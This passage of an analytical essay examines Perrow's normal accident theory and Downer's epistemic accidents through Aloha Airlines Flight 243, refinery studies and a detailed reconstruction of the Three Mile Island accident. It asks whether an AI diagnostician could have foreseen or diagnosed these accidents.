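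The calculation with a billion coincidences also assumes that faults occur independently. If a plant is poorly maintained or under pressure to keep running, many faults become likely at once. The plant's poor state might then serve as a warning even though no single fault does. Consistent with this, Perrow lists a good deal of equipment that was out of order at Three Mile Island in the weeks before the accident. But he adds that this is fairly normal in complex industrial systems. Ammonia plants, a mature part of the chemical industry, averaged ten or eleven shutdowns a year and had a fire about every eleven months. A monitor that raised the alarm whenever many things were wrong would do so often, and nearly all of its alarms would not be followed by an accident.

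The remaining part of Downer's argument supports a more modest conclusion than his. Some dangerous combinations involve connections that no one has recorded, so no search through recorded faults will find them. A reasoner who considers failures together could find others. How many fall into each group depends on how well people have described the plant.

### Aloha Airlines Flight 243

Downer thinks that some accidents with only one cause are unavoidable too. He calls an accident epistemic when it happens because an engineering belief proves false despite good reasons to hold it beforehand. This suggests that simplifying a system would not remove every accident that nobody could foresee. He developed the idea further in *737-Cabriolet* (2011), an article in the *American Journal of Sociology* named after its main example, an airliner that lost part of its roof.

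On 28 April 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 left Hilo for another Hawaiian island. At 24,000 feet, an eighteen-foot strip of the fuselage tore away, exposing the first-class passengers to the open air. One flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, was swept out and died, and sixty-five people were injured. The pilots could still control the aircraft and landed it at Kahului Airport.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents in the United States, found the cause in the joints between the fuselage's aluminium sheets. Boeing had glued the sheets together imperfectly. Salt water got between them, corroded them and forced them apart. This put stress on the rivets, and fatigue cracks formed in the metal.

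Engineers already knew that some early 737s had such flaws and that the flaws led to cracks. They did not expect a catastrophe, because they believed that fatigue cracks grow slowly enough for routine inspections to catch them and that any tear would stay small. The designers had divided the skin into panels ten inches square, each surrounded by straps meant to turn a spreading crack aside. If the skin tore, a single panel was supposed to flap open and let the air out in a controlled way. For extra safety, the design allowed for a crack of up to forty inches.

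Inspectors knew that tiny cracks could form around rivet holes and were very hard to detect early. The industry did not worry much, because engineers thought no such crack could grow from an imperceptible size to forty inches between two inspections. On Flight 243, however, many tiny cracks along a row of rivets suddenly joined into one crack longer than forty inches, and the straps did not stop it.

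Boeing had tested these beliefs. Its engineers expected the worst tears to come from a broken engine blade, so they drove two fifteen-inch blades into a pressurized section of fuselage, and the skin flapped open as intended. They also pressurized and depressurized half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the aircraft's design life, and found no major cracks. When some 737s in service approached the end of their design life, Boeing bought an old one and tested it, and it also performed as the calculations had predicted.

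But none of these fuselages resembled the one that failed. The aircraft used for Flight 243 dated from 1969, had badly bonded joints and flew in warm, salty air. The test section was new, properly bonded and kept in a dry laboratory. The old airframe was also properly bonded, and had not been flying in Hawaii. Engineers believed that fatigue depended mainly on how often a fuselage was pressurized, so they reproduced the pressure but not the salty air. Their tests therefore relied on part of the theory they were testing.

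Downer (2019) argues in *On Ignorance and Apocalypse* that every test has this problem. The number of factors that might matter is potentially infinite, while testers can control only a few, which they choose using their theories. Another test could check that choice, but it would depend on further choices, so testing can never give certainty. A fully representative trial of the 737 would have taken decades and hundreds or even thousands of aircraft. Downer concludes that no "application of intelligence" will ever solve the problem of accidents, though he accepts that people can make them much rarer.

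The conclusion is plausible for an AI that has only the evidence engineers already hold. However well it reasoned, it could not have inferred from tests on sound joints how corroded ones behave. It might still have noticed that Boeing had never tested a badly bonded fuselage in salt air, and asked for such a test. The relevant facts were all available before the accident, but nobody connected them, which makes Aloha look more like Perrow's cases than Downer allows.

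### Which accidents come back, and what they teach

By Perrow's definitions, Aloha was a component failure accident, because a single structure failed from a familiar cause. Perrow thought such accidents were preventable. Downer believes Perrow recognized that engineers don't fully understand some processes, such as certain chemical reactions, but overlooked that they can be wrong about the things they think they understand.

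Epistemic accidents are likely to recur until someone finds the mistake. Downer argues that if Flight 243 had vanished into the ocean, other 737s would have failed in the same way. Something similar happened to the de Havilland Comet, an early British jet airliner. One broke up in 1954, and investigators could not work out why because the wreckage was in the sea. Four months later, another failed from the same cause. Investigators then recovered the wreckage and discovered that the corners of the square windows concentrated stress in the metal, and aircraft have had oval windows ever since.

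Engineers can therefore learn a lot from an epistemic accident. After Aloha, they revised their understanding of metal fatigue and paid more attention to how cracks grow, and Downer reports no similar incident since. He credits much of the reliability of modern airliners to decades of such lessons. The head of the American aviation regulator told Congress in 1980 that understanding aircraft takes fifty, sixty or seventy years. Manufacturers were slow to replace aluminium with composites because much of what they had learned about aluminium would no longer apply. Perrow, by contrast, listed exotic new materials among the things that make flying safer.

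In Downer's view, normal accidents teach engineers almost nothing. The investigators of Three Mile Island already knew that valves stick and that indicator lights mislead people. They learned only that an improbable combination of such problems had occurred, and that combination was unlikely to recur.

This is too strong for Three Mile Island itself. *Accidents, Normal* reports that, besides the misleading pockets of steam, there was a reaction between the zirconium in the core and water that the designers had not conceived of. An adviser to the governor of Pennsylvania was assured that this reaction would not happen. The accident exposed these false beliefs about reactor physics. Babcock & Wilcox also changed its design so that the reactor would shut down whenever the turbine did, which made the plant less dependent on the relief valve. So the accident at the centre of Perrow's theory was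 partly epistemic, and it taught engineers something they could use elsewhere.

The two labels probably describe parts of an accident better than whole accidents, but the distinction still matters for what an AI could contribute. When the cause is a false belief, an AI that read every incident report might recognize the mistake after a minor failure, before a second aircraft or reactor failed in the same way. Past reports are much less helpful when the cause is a rare coincidence of details.

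### How strong is "unavoidable"?

Downer's general argument supports the claim that some false beliefs and some dangerous combinations will always remain. When he calls individual accidents unavoidable, he goes further and implies that particular ones had to remain, which his argument does not support. Similarly, a long book usually goes to press with misprints in it, yet a careful proofreader could have caught any one of them.

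One of his own examples shows the difference. In the 1990s, a German company altered a common soil bacterium so that it would turn plant waste into alcohol, leaving a sludge that farmers could use as fertilizer. The first safety tests in the United States used sterile soil, on the assumption that other soil organisms did not matter. Researchers in Oregon then added the sludge to living soil with wheat growing in it, and the wheat died within two weeks. People still dispute how close the world came to a disaster, and the lead researcher withdrew her claim that the regulator had formally approved field trials. But the Oregon group found the false assumption before anyone released the bacterium, by running a different test. A better reasoner might suggest more such tests.

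Aloha is open to a similar objection. The investigators blamed the airline's "deficient" maintenance programme, which suggests that better inspection could have prevented the accident. Aloha replied that it had complied with every requirement and that its practices were typical, and Downer notes that the airline faced few sanctions, if any. He accepts that others may prefer a more conventional explanation, and says that his thesis doesn't depend on this case. He argues that if some accidents come from false beliefs, and even the best-founded beliefs are uncertain, epistemic accidents must exist. This argument makes their existence very likely, but it doesn't show how common they are or which accidents belong in the category.

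Fukushima shows how hard that can be to decide. In 2019, Downer argued that it was at least partly an epistemic accident. The flood defences performed as designed, but the designers had relied on the best seismology of their time, which underestimated how large an earthquake and tsunami could be. Perrow took the opposite view, because the plant's operator admitted in 2012 that it had chosen to ignore warnings about both dangers. The two accounts are compatible if the designers' estimates were reasonable when they designed the plant but stopped being reasonable later. Downer concedes in a footnote that the design arguably did not reflect the best seismology available by the time of the accident. On this view, an accident that nobody could have foreseen when a plant opened can become avoidable while the plant is still running, if someone keeps checking the old assumptions.

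People could also call an accident epistemic to escape blame. Downer acknowledges this risk but offers no rule for telling honest error from negligence. He says any epistemic accident will look foreseeable afterwards, but so will an accident that somebody should have foreseen. He does not treat every failure as blameless, however. When part of the fuselage broke away from an Alaska Airlines 737 in January 2024, his *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* treated it as a simple and preventable error in manufacturing or maintenance.

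Airliners are a further difficulty for him because they fail so seldom. Downer (2024), in *Rational Accidents*, accepts that by his own argument nobody should be able to make a technology that reliable. He attributes their reliability to practices special to aviation that transfer poorly to other technologies. Manufacturers change their designs slowly, and they have learned from hundreds of accidents. A society can tolerate learning this way about aircraft because the harm from each crash, however terrible, is limited, but it could not tolerate hundreds of reactor meltdowns.

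### What the structural reading predicts

Under the structural reading, a superhuman AI diagnostician could still limit the damage, sometimes greatly, where the process is slow and the instruments give it enough information. But it could not prevent the accidents, because it would start only after the failures had already interacted.

The two readings differ more clearly about anticipation. Suppose an AI searched a plant continuously for dangerous combinations, and engineers fixed each one it found. If accidents came only from a lack of understanding, surprises should become rarer until they almost stopped. If accidents came from the plant's structure, surprises should decline at first and then level off, because unrecorded connections would remain and some repairs would create new ones. Records of minor incidents could show which was happening long before there were enough serious accidents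 to tell.

Perrow's remedies do not depend on foreseeing any particular accident. In 2012, he recommended building systems from modules, so that a failure in one module would not spread to the others, whatever had caused it. Engineers could also test each module separately instead of testing the whole system. Some of his other proposals are simpler. In 2001, he wrote that spent nuclear fuel doesn't need to sit in pools on top of reactors. In 1981, he suggested occasionally letting rivers flood thinly populated land instead of building huge dams above towns.

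He still advised abandoning systems that could not be modularized or decentralized, among which he counted existing nuclear plants. Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist, complained that the theory offers little help in preventing accidents. Downer thinks this is a virtue, because it forces people to accept that they cannot prevent every accident. He writes that the only complete defence against normal accidents is not to build certain systems.

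Downer's argument implies a drawback to redesign. Engineers learn much of what they know from long experience with particular designs, and some of that knowledge stops applying when the design changes. A simpler reactor would have fewer hidden interactions, but it would rest on assumptions that years of operation had not tested. The risk of system accidents would fall, but the risk of epistemic accidents might rise for a time. An AI diagnostician would probably be least useful in the new plant's early years, because it would have no history of failures there to learn from.

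## Whether complexity belongs to the system or to the people facing it

Perrow judges a system's complexity in two ways. He defines complex interactions by what people can see and understand, but when he explains why some systems have more of them, he mostly describes how engineers have built those systems. The two ways usually give the same result, because a plant with crowded, interconnected equipment tends to confuse its staff. The results can differ when the staff learn something new about a plant, since their understanding has changed though its construction has not.

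An AI could make the disagreement much larger. If complexity depends on who is looking, a plant that is complex for people could be linear for an AI that understood it well enough. By Perrow's theory, the plant would then no longer be prone to system accidents, even though the plant itself had not changed. If complexity belongs to the plant, the AI would operate it unusually well, but the plant would still be dangerous.

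### Eight features of complex systems

*Accidents, Normal* lists eight features of complex systems and the linear opposite of each.

| Complex systems | Linear systems | What the feature means |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity | Spatial segregation | Parts stand close together, so trouble in one can reach an unrelated one |
| Common-mode connections | Dedicated connections | One part serves several others, which all suffer if it fails |
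| Interconnected subsystems | Segregated subsystems | One stage depends on another, for example by using its waste heat |
| Limited substitutions | Easy substitutions | Only particular people, parts or materials will do |
| Feedback loops | Few feedback loops | The result of one step changes an earlier step |
| Multiple and interacting controls | Single-purpose, segregated controls | Several controls affect the same thing, or one control affects several things |
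| Indirect information | Direct information | Staff have to infer the state of the plant from something else |
| Limited understanding | Extensive understanding | Staff know that a process works but not fully why |

The first six features describe the system, and the last two, indirect information and limited understanding, describe what people can know about it. But information is indirect because of the instruments, which are part of the plant, so only limited understanding lies entirely with the observer. The misleading light at Three Mile Island would have shown an AI exactly what it showed the operators, although an AI might have made better use of the other readings.

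Some of the structural features also depend partly on people. *A Normal Accident Theory-Based Complexity Assessment Methodology for Safety-Related Embedded Computer Systems* (Sammarco, 2003) restates the list and describes the feedback loops of complex systems as "unfamiliar or unintended". Although whether a loop was intended is a fact about the design, its unfamiliarity depends on what the people dealing with the system know.

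Elsewhere, Perrow's wording doesn't mention people. The essay *when accidents are normal* quotes him on interactions in which one component affects others "outside the normal production sequence, either by design or not by design". An engineer could look for these interactions by comparing the plant with its production plan, even if they had never confused anyone. *Perrow's `System Accidents'*, which applies the theory to an aviation example, also treats interactive complexity as a matter of how complex the interfaces between parts are.

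The structural features can produce the cognitive ones. SINTEF points out that feedback controls keep a plant stable by compensating for disturbances, which hides their causes. If a part overheats and automatic cooling brings its temperature back to normal, the thermometer shows nothing wrong. An AI reading the same thermometer would also miss the problem, unless it noticed that the cooling was running when it shouldn't be.

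### One plant under both tests

The petrochemical plant with the reformer shows how the two tests can give different results. Perrow's account of the accident covers at least four of the eight features. Subsystems affected one another, since using an auxiliary boiler had an effect nobody expected. Several things influenced the same temperatures, including fuel pressure, fan speed, stuck louvers, and heat from the zinc oxide used to remove sulphur. The operators relied on indirect information about the fuel, and nobody yet understood where the surplus went. On the day of the accident, the plant was complex by both tests.

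The engineers later worked out what the surplus fuel was doing. If they had then changed only what the operators knew, the link between fuel pressure and temperature would have become familiar, and so a linear interaction by the definition. By the list, only the last of the eight features would have changed, and only in part, while the boiler, the fan and the louvers would affect the temperatures as before. If the people who understood the problem later left, as one engineer at the plant feared they would, the interaction would become complex again by the definition. It could also be linear for one shift and complex for another at the same time, if only one of them knew about the link.

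That sounds absurd if complexity is a property of the plant, but Perrow writes on page 78 that, strictly speaking, systems are not linear or complex, "only their interactions are". Learning about the fuel therefore changes one interaction and leaves the others alone. On the most charitable interpretation, the six structural features determine how many interactions could surprise someone, and the definition covers those that still do. An AI that studied the plant would reduce the number of surprises without changing the features that produce them. How close to zero it could bring that number is an empirical question that the definition can't answer.

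### "Superhuman operators"

The same engineer wrote that a system "needs some modification" if it is so complex and so closely meshed that it takes "superhuman operators to constrain the process within safe limits". Perrow quotes this on pages 119 and 120 of *Normal Accidents* and states in a footnote that he added the emphasis on "superhuman operators". The engineer may have meant the phrase only as a figure of speech.

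The sentence alone seems to support the structural reading, because it calls for a change to the plant, but the sentences around it are more mixed. The engineer thought that anything above 900°F was too hot, and that operators could stay within this limit without all the changes he recommended. He attributed the failure to "lack of operating experience and incomplete mechanical diagnosis". By diagnosis he apparently meant studying how the plant behaves, not working out what is wrong during an accident. He also warned that the next generation of reformers would probably have the same trouble "unless some help is given the plant operators". He worried that operators would not keep the necessary knowledge, but he never claimed that it would be useless.

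An AI weakens that worry, since it need not lose its knowledge when staff leave. It would also be a form of the help he asked for. He objects to a design that needs operators nobody can hire, so his objection has less force if such operators become available. They would still need information about the state of the plant. Perrow comments that checking every component and interaction at this plant would take a great deal of instrumentation. The owners added some during the rebuilding, but he thought there was not much anyone could reasonably do about the louvers. An AI might infer from several temperatures that a louver had stuck, but the same temperatures might also fit a wrong fan speed.

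Perrow also reports that a discussant said the plant's newness was not the problem, because staff at older plants were struggling too. If so, experience alone had not made such plants understandable to the people who ran them. That could mean the plants were too complex for any operator, or only for human operators.

### How systems became more linear

Perrow says that most systems avoid interactive complexity if they can, and that over time they become more linear "by design". This supports the structural reading if the systems themselves changed in his examples, and not just people's understanding of them.

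In air traffic control, people learned from experience what could go wrong and used that knowledge to change the system. *Normal Accidents* says that systems of this kind acquired better designs, equipment and procedures "with experience", and that people then "avoided" the unsuspected interactions, not that they understood them. In 2001 Perrow added that separation rules and narrow routes had loosened the coupling once they became technically feasible. If two aircraft never come near each other, a controller doesn't need to know what would happen if they did. But controllers need to know where aircraft are to keep them apart, and radar gave them much more direct information about this than pilots' reports had.

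The jet engine is better evidence for the structural reading. Perrow doesn't detail why it is more linear than the piston engine, but the mechanical difference is clear. A piston engine has many parts that move back and forth in a fixed order, while the main moving parts of a jet engine rotate. When airlines began to use jets, engineers had decades of experience with piston engines and much less with jets. If complexity were only a lack of understanding, the jet engine should have been more complex at first. Perrow's description of it as more linear therefore makes sense mainly as a claim about how it is built.

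NORAD used both kinds of remedy after its false missile warnings. Its equipment continually sent test messages to the command posts to confirm that the channel was open. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with a zero for the number of missiles, and a faulty chip turned the zero into a two. NORAD installed monitors, which improved the information its staff had. It also changed the format of the test message, which made it much harder for a faulty one to look like an attack, even if nobody was watching.

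In all these examples, people put what they had learned into the design, so that the next crew would not need to know it. An unmodified plant with a superhuman diagnostician would instead depend on the diagnostician's understanding every day. Perrow's examples offer no real precedent for this. The nearest is the engineer's belief that better-informed operators could have run the reformer safely as it was.

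### Complex for whom?

Even among people, whether an interaction is complex can depend on who is looking. Sammarco describes a machine with an automatic and a manual mode. A worker switches it to manual to clear jammed material, then switches it back. He expects it to continue from the state he left it in, but it resumes from its last automatic state, and the moving parts injure him. For the worker, this is a system accident, because he neither planned nor expected what the machine did. For the designer, the machine did exactly what it was supposed to do. A manager might call it human error and ask for more training.

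In this case, the designer had the necessary understanding before the accident, but the worker didn't. An observer who finds a system linear can help only if that observer is the one acting or can inform whoever is acting in time. An AI that understood the machine completely would not have helped the worker unless it could warn him or stop the machine.

Complexity can also change during an event. SINTEF reports Karl Weick's argument about the 1977 collision of two jumbo jets at Tenerife airport. The airport was extremely crowded that day, visibility was poor, and very large aircraft had to use a narrow runway. SINTEF says the system must have been more complex than on an ordinary day, "at least from the air traffic controllers' point of view". That qualification understates the change, because crowding puts aircraft closer together, which is the first feature on Perrow's list, and poor visibility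 leaves controllers with less direct information. Both would also have been problems for an AI in the tower.

Snorre A, an oil and gas platform in the Norwegian North Sea, is a harder case. In 2004 a crew was working to reuse a damaged well. According to SINTEF, the planners considered the well somewhat complex but did not think the operation especially complex or dangerous. On 28 November the crew lost control of the well, and gas escaped through the damaged casing about 1,500 metres below the seabed. The crew couldn't observe this directly and had only vague signs, such as an expected pressure increase that did not appear and an apparent gain in fluid that could also occur in a normal operation. They still understood little after the first gas alarms, and recognised the situation only when people went to look and saw the sea "boiling" with gas.

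The planners thought the operation was fairly simple and were wrong, which is evidence that complexity is not purely a matter of opinion. An AI watching the well might have put the vague signs together sooner, but the decisive evidence came from someone looking at the water. If complexity depends on what an observer can see, some interactions could be more complex for an AI connected only to the instruments than for a person standing on deck.

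### Hopkins's objection and the refinery studies

This ambiguity supports a well-known criticism. In *The limits of normal accident theory*, Hopkins (1999) called Perrow's concepts "ill-defined" and said this led to serious ambiguities about what the theory covers. He also complained that there were no criteria for measuring complexity and coupling. The geographer Robert Kates had said in 1986 that, without clear criteria, Perrow's examples seemed "anecdotal, inconsistent, and subjective". Perrow's chart places more than twenty kinds of system by complexity and coupling, from nuclear plants to the post office, but its axes have no units.

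The theory risks becoming circular. If the only evidence that a plant is complex is that its staff couldn't understand its last accident, then the claim that complex plants have incomprehensible accidents is true by definition, and no accident could count against it. Someone classifying the operation at Snorre A could have called it linear a week before the blowout and complex a week after. Perrow treated complexity as a matter of degree, which is a partial answer because borderline cases then don't refute him. But Hopkins's objection is about what the scale measures as well as where to draw a line on it.

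A better answer is to measure the plants first and count their accidents separately. Frederick Wolf and Eli Berniker did this for the petroleum industry, and Perrow wrote in 2001 that their work "operationalizes effectively" both concepts and supports his theory. In *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001), Wolf notes that the theory had been tested very few times since 1984.

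Sammarco describes the design of Wolf's doctoral study, which covered 36 refineries operating from 1992 to 1997. Wolf treated a refinery as a set of processes joined by pipes. At certain points, called nodes, the staff monitor and control quantities such as flow, pressure and temperature. His index of complexity is the largest number of different states the refinery could be in:

C = the product of Q(i, j, k) over every process i, node j and quantity k

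Here Q(i, j, k) is the number of states that quantity k can take at node j of process i. For example, if a node has three quantities and each can be low, normal or high, it has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible states. Ten such nodes together have 27^10, or about 206 trillion, possible states. Wolf classed continuous processes as tightly coupled, and batch and semi-continuous processes as less so. Refineries with high complexity and tight coupling had more accidental releases of hazardous material, and more fires and explosions.

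The result is important because the index doesn't depend on anyone's confusion. But the index probably doesn't measure what Perrow meant by complexity. He wrote that a complex system need not have many components or many stages of production, and that making F-16 fighters is linear although it is "anything but simple". An assembly line, his standard example of a linear system, would also score 206 trillion if it had ten stations, each with the same three measurements. A refinery with more processes and pipes also has more places where something can leak, even if its failures never interact. Sammarco notes that the index applies only to refineries and that the study covered a narrow range of accidents. Many releases and fires are presumably component failure accidents, so the result doesn't show that complex refineries have more system accidents in particular.

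The study also can't separate the two readings, because people ran all 36 refineries. If accidents happen because a plant has too many possible states for its staff to track, the more complex refineries would have more accidents. The same would be true if the number of states caused accidents no matter who was in charge.

*Normal accident theory validated* (Wolf, 2002) studied 70 American refineries from 1993 to 1997 and found a relationship between a refinery's resources and how often it accidentally released hazardous substances (p = .01, meaning that chance alone would produce a relationship at least this strong about one time in a hundred). Wolf suggested that tight coupling may come from managers' budget decisions as well as from the manufacturing process. If he is right, some of a plant's danger comes from those decisions rather than from its equipment or its operators' understanding.

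### An experiment with office lights

Sammarco measured structure and perception separately and then compared them. In *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, he called a system's structure its internal complexity and the behaviour users experience its external complexity. He drew three structural features from Perrow's theory (interconnections, common-mode connections and multiple controls) and proposed fifteen ways to measure them on a diagram of how a system's variables depend on one another.

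One of these measures is the number of independent paths through the diagram, which for a simple diagram equals the number of links minus the number of points plus two. A single chain of four points has three links, which gives one path. Sammarco's example of a nonlinear system has four points and seven links, which gives five. A chain of any length has one path, so this measure avoids the difficulty with the assembly line.

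Sammarco then recruited 32 volunteers, mostly technical staff at his institute, to operate a simulated system for controlling office lights. Each volunteer did three sets of tasks, once with a more complex version and once with a simpler one, and rated how predictable, easy to observe and easy to use the system was. He discarded the answers of four people who had given almost everything top marks, contrary to the observers' notes. On a scale from one to five, the median ratings for predictability were 2.4 to 2.7 for the complex version and 4.3 to 5.0 for the simpler one. Ratings for ease of observation and ease of use also fell with complexity, but by less. Five of the fifteen structural measures were related to the ratings.

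Sammarco's experiment shows that structural and cognitive complexity are connected, at least for one small system and a fairly uniform group of people. When the system's structure became more complex, the same people found its behaviour harder to predict. Sammarco acknowledges that the results may not hold for other systems or users. The experiment also changed the system while using the same kind of observer throughout, but settling the dispute over Perrow's theory requires changing the observer too.

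Someone could repeat Sammarco's experiment with people and an AI, asking both to predict what the system will do next instead of rating how predictable it seems. If the AI did equally well on both versions while people did much worse on the complex one, that would show that some complexity depends on the observer. But Sammarco's office lighting system had a complete formal specification, and an AI that had read it could probably predict either version almost perfectly. The experiment would be more informative in a plant like the one with the reformer, where even the engineers had not known what the surplus fuel would do.

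## Whether Three Mile Island could have been foreseen or diagnosed in time

Perrow built his theory on Three Mile Island, and the record of that accident is detailed enough to test both readings. The cognitive reading implies that the evidence in the control room was enough to find the leak before the core overheated. The structural reading implies that nobody could have described the accident beforehand. Both claims are hard to judge fairly because everyone who studies the record already knows the outcome.

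### What the instruments showed

The operators could read the coolant's pressure and temperature, the water level in the pressurizer, and the temperature of the drain pipe that carries away whatever escapes through the relief valve. The pipe leads to a tank on the floor of the containment building, the strong, sealed building around the reactor. If the tank overflows, the water collects in a sump. The times below run from when the first pump stopped, shortly after 4 a.m.

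| Time | What happened | What it suggested |
|---|---|---|
| 13 seconds | Pressure fell to 2,205 pounds per square inch (psi), where the relief valve should have closed, and kept falling | Little, since coolant shrinks as it cools after a shutdown |
| 48 seconds | The pressurizer level began to rise while the pressure fell | Little yet, since the operators had just started an extra pump |
| 2 minutes | Pressure dropped sharply and the emergency pumps started automatically | Coolant was probably escaping |
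| 5½ minutes | The coolant reached its boiling point | Steam was forming outside the pressurizer |
| 10 minutes | An alarm signalled high water in the sump | Something was leaking inside the building |
| 15 minutes | A safety disc on the drain tank burst | The leak was coming through the drain pipe |
| 20 minutes | Neutron detectors gave a count above normal | Steam was displacing water in the core |
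| 1 hour | The main coolant pumps began to shake badly | They were pumping steam as well as water |

The evidence for an open relief valve became strong in the third minute. The steam generators had boiled dry after about a minute and three quarters, so the coolant was warming and expanding again, and the emergency pumps were adding about 1,000 gallons a minute. Both should have raised the pressure in a closed system, but it kept falling, so coolant was probably escaping. A leak in an ordinary pipe would at first have lowered the water level in the pressurizer along with the pressure. The relief valve sits on top of the pressurizer, so when it is open, the pressure can fall while the water level rises.

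Anyone who compared the pressure and temperature gauges could have inferred within six minutes that the coolant was boiling. Water boils at a higher temperature under higher pressure, and engineers look up the exact figures in a steam table. The boiling point is about 650°F at 2,200 psi and about 545°F at 1,000 psi, so coolant at 580°F is liquid at the first pressure and turns to steam at the second. Perrow argues that the other readings misled the crew because water was vaporizing in the core, and "that information was not available". No instrument displayed the vaporization, and the reactor had no gauge for the water level in the core, but the crew could have inferred it from the pressure and temperature.

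The drain pipe and its tank then showed where the coolant was going. By about fifteen minutes into the accident, the readings together pointed to an open valve at the top of the pressurizer. The first fuel rods seem to have ruptured at around 6 a.m., so a correct diagnosis at fifteen minutes would have left more than an hour and a half to act.

The crew did not need to be certain, either. A block valve below the relief valve served as a backup in case the relief valve stuck. They could have closed it for a few minutes and watched whether the pressure recovered. They could even have avoided the accident without finding the leak, because the emergency pumps at full flow would have kept enough water in the system.

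### Why the crew saw something else

More than a hundred alarms went off within minutes. Craig Faust, one of the two control room operators, later told the President's Commission that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away because it gave the crew no useful information. The crew had good reason to doubt the most useful readings.

The drain pipe is the clearest case. One emergency procedure stated that a temperature of 200°F there indicated an open relief valve. But the relief valve or a neighbouring one had been leaking for weeks, and the shift supervisor, William Zewe, had seen readings of about 198°F in normal operation. He remembered a reading of around 230°F that morning and attributed it to heat left over from the valve's brief opening, which he expected to fade slowly. That explanation was reasonable for the first few minutes but became less so the longer the pipe stayed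 hot. The computer recorded a peak of 285°F.

Perrow thinks the operators may have misread the display because a higher figure didn't fit what they believed was happening. He says they would have acted differently if they had known the higher figure. The computer's printout would have shown it to them, but the paper had jammed, and at one point the printout was running an hour and a half behind.

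The crew also had an explanation for the low pressure. Eight minutes in, Faust found the closed feedwater valves and opened them, and cold water rushed into the steam generators. One supervisor recalled thinking that the cold water had made the coolant shrink. Shrinkage would lower the pressure, but it would also lower the pressurizer level, and that level was high.

The crew responded to the water in the sump but did not pursue the more important question of where it came from. Edward Frederick, the other operator, learned by telephone that the water was more than six feet deep and checked the figure on the computer. He didn't know its source, and it might have been radioactive, so he sensibly recommended turning off the pumps that were sending it to another building.

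Investigators disagreed about how much to blame the operators. The President's Commission found that their mistakes had turned "what should have been a minor incident" into a major accident, but it also found that their training was deficient and that equipment failures had helped to hide the plant's condition. Perrow quotes a consultants' report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that attributed the errors to the equipment's design and presentation of information, the procedures and the training, rather than to deficiencies in the operators.

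*Book Review Normal Accidents*, the Ohio University course review, goes further, arguing that operators could not reasonably have been expected to know of any of the four original failures. That is fair for the relief valve in the first minutes, but less so for the feedwater valves, because they had two indicator lights and a tag covered only one.

Training explains much of the crew's failure to diagnose the accident in time. The industry trained operators for what it called design-based accidents, in which one major thing fails and a backup takes over. It did not simulate accidents with several failures, and Perrow accepts that there was a reason, since the possible combinations are nearly limitless. But to recognize this combination without having rehearsed it, the crew needed to know that steam can form outside the pressurizer and raise its water level while the system is losing water.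 That fact applies to many combinations of failures.

### The newcomer, and the experts who were baffled

*Accidents, Normal* credits a "fresh arrival" with the insight that kept the accident from getting worse. Perrow writes that without that person, the whole core could have melted and broken through the containment. But the testimony does not establish who had the insight.

Soon after 6 a.m., four managers held a conference call. One of them, Leland Rogers, who represented Babcock & Wilcox at the site, remembered asking whether the block valve had been shut. George Kunder, the plant's head of technical support, didn't know, so he sent someone to find out and was soon told it was shut. Frederick testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested closing it, but also that the crew closed it because they could think of nothing else to do. They shut it at 6:22, two hours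 and 22 minutes after the relief valve had opened.

If the shift supervisor had the idea of closing the valve, the case supports the view that someone arriving fresh could read the same panel correctly. If it was Rogers, someone who could not see the panel asked the right question by telephone. If the crew closed the valve only because they had run out of ideas, nobody had diagnosed the fault first. The cognitive reading's best evidence is therefore weaker than Perrow's summary suggests, although the instrument readings support the same conclusion without it.

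Kunder, also a newcomer, reached the control room at about 4:45, when the drain tank had already burst and six feet of water lay in the sump. He had never seen the pressurizer level so high while the pressure was so low, and he was as puzzled as the others. A fresh look helped only if the person knew what the pattern could mean or thought to check the one valve that everyone assumed was closed.

The course review gives a plausible reason why a fresh observer helps. Once the first few results fit an early guess, people forget that the guess was tentative, and later results that contradict it seem mysterious. An AI that had been watching since the first alarm could make the same mistake. But its owners could start a new copy, with no memory of the earlier guesses, every ten minutes. It would be harder to bring in new shift supervisors that often.

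After closing the valve, the crew still didn't realize how much water was missing, and they did not return the emergency pumps to high flow for almost another hour. By 6:48, as much as two thirds of the twelve-foot core stood above the water. The crew restored high flow at 7:20 but kept it up for only 18 minutes. A diagnosis that covered only the valve would have missed the most important fact by then, that the core was uncovered.

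Perrow counters that the manufacturer's own experts at the site were baffled too. Even a Babcock & Wilcox official who blamed the operators called the indicators' behavior "a mysterious performance". This is good evidence that a better-qualified crew would not have managed easily, but it isn't evidence that the readings were insufficient to diagnose the accident. Other engineers at the same company had understood this pattern more than a year earlier, after seeing it at another plant.

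### What people knew beforehand

Perrow counts at least eleven earlier failures of such relief valves at other plants. The valve had also failed once before at the same reactor. Until that failure, the control room had no easy way to tell whether the valve was open, and the owner responded by installing the indicator light that later misled the crew.

The closest precedent was the stuck valve at Davis-Besse in September 1977. Babcock & Wilcox sent an engineer named Kelley to investigate. He then gave a seminar on the operators' mistake of cutting back the emergency water and wrote a memo suggesting that the company warn every plant with the same equipment.

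His superior, Dunn, circulated the memo. One engineer misunderstood it and sent a reply dismissing the concern. Dunn persisted, and the memo moved slowly up to the customer services division, where a manager named Karrasch said he had given it to two subordinates. Neither remembered seeing it. Months of phone calls brought no answer. Eventually an engineer named Walters met Karrasch at the water cooler and asked about it. Karrasch, on his way to a meeting, said something like "it's okay, no problem." Walters wondered which problem he meant, but let the matter drop.

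The Commission treated this as a failure of communication, but there was also a technical disagreement. Some of the company's experts feared that leaving the emergency pumps running in such cases would fill the pressurizer completely, which engineers call "going solid" and which can damage parts of the system. Perrow gives this fear as the reason the memo was held up for so long. Meanwhile, the training department assured Dunn's side that operators already had instructions not to cut back the pumps when the reactor was losing coolant. Those instructions did exist, but they didn't help because neither crew knew at the time that its reactor was losing coolant.

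The other warning came from outside the company. Carlyle Michelson was an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public utility that was considering a reactor from Babcock & Wilcox. He wrote a long analysis that described the accident's main steps. In his account, a leak starts and the emergency pumps come on. Conditions in the pressurizer and the core then move in opposite directions. The operators fear going solid, so they cut back the pumps, which puts the core at risk. Michelson sent the analysis to the NRC in November 1977. The NRC replied that it understood the problem, but it told nobody else and seems to have lost the document in its files. Babcock & Wilcox received the analysis in April 1978 and answered nine months later, two months before the accident, that it had considered all these matters.

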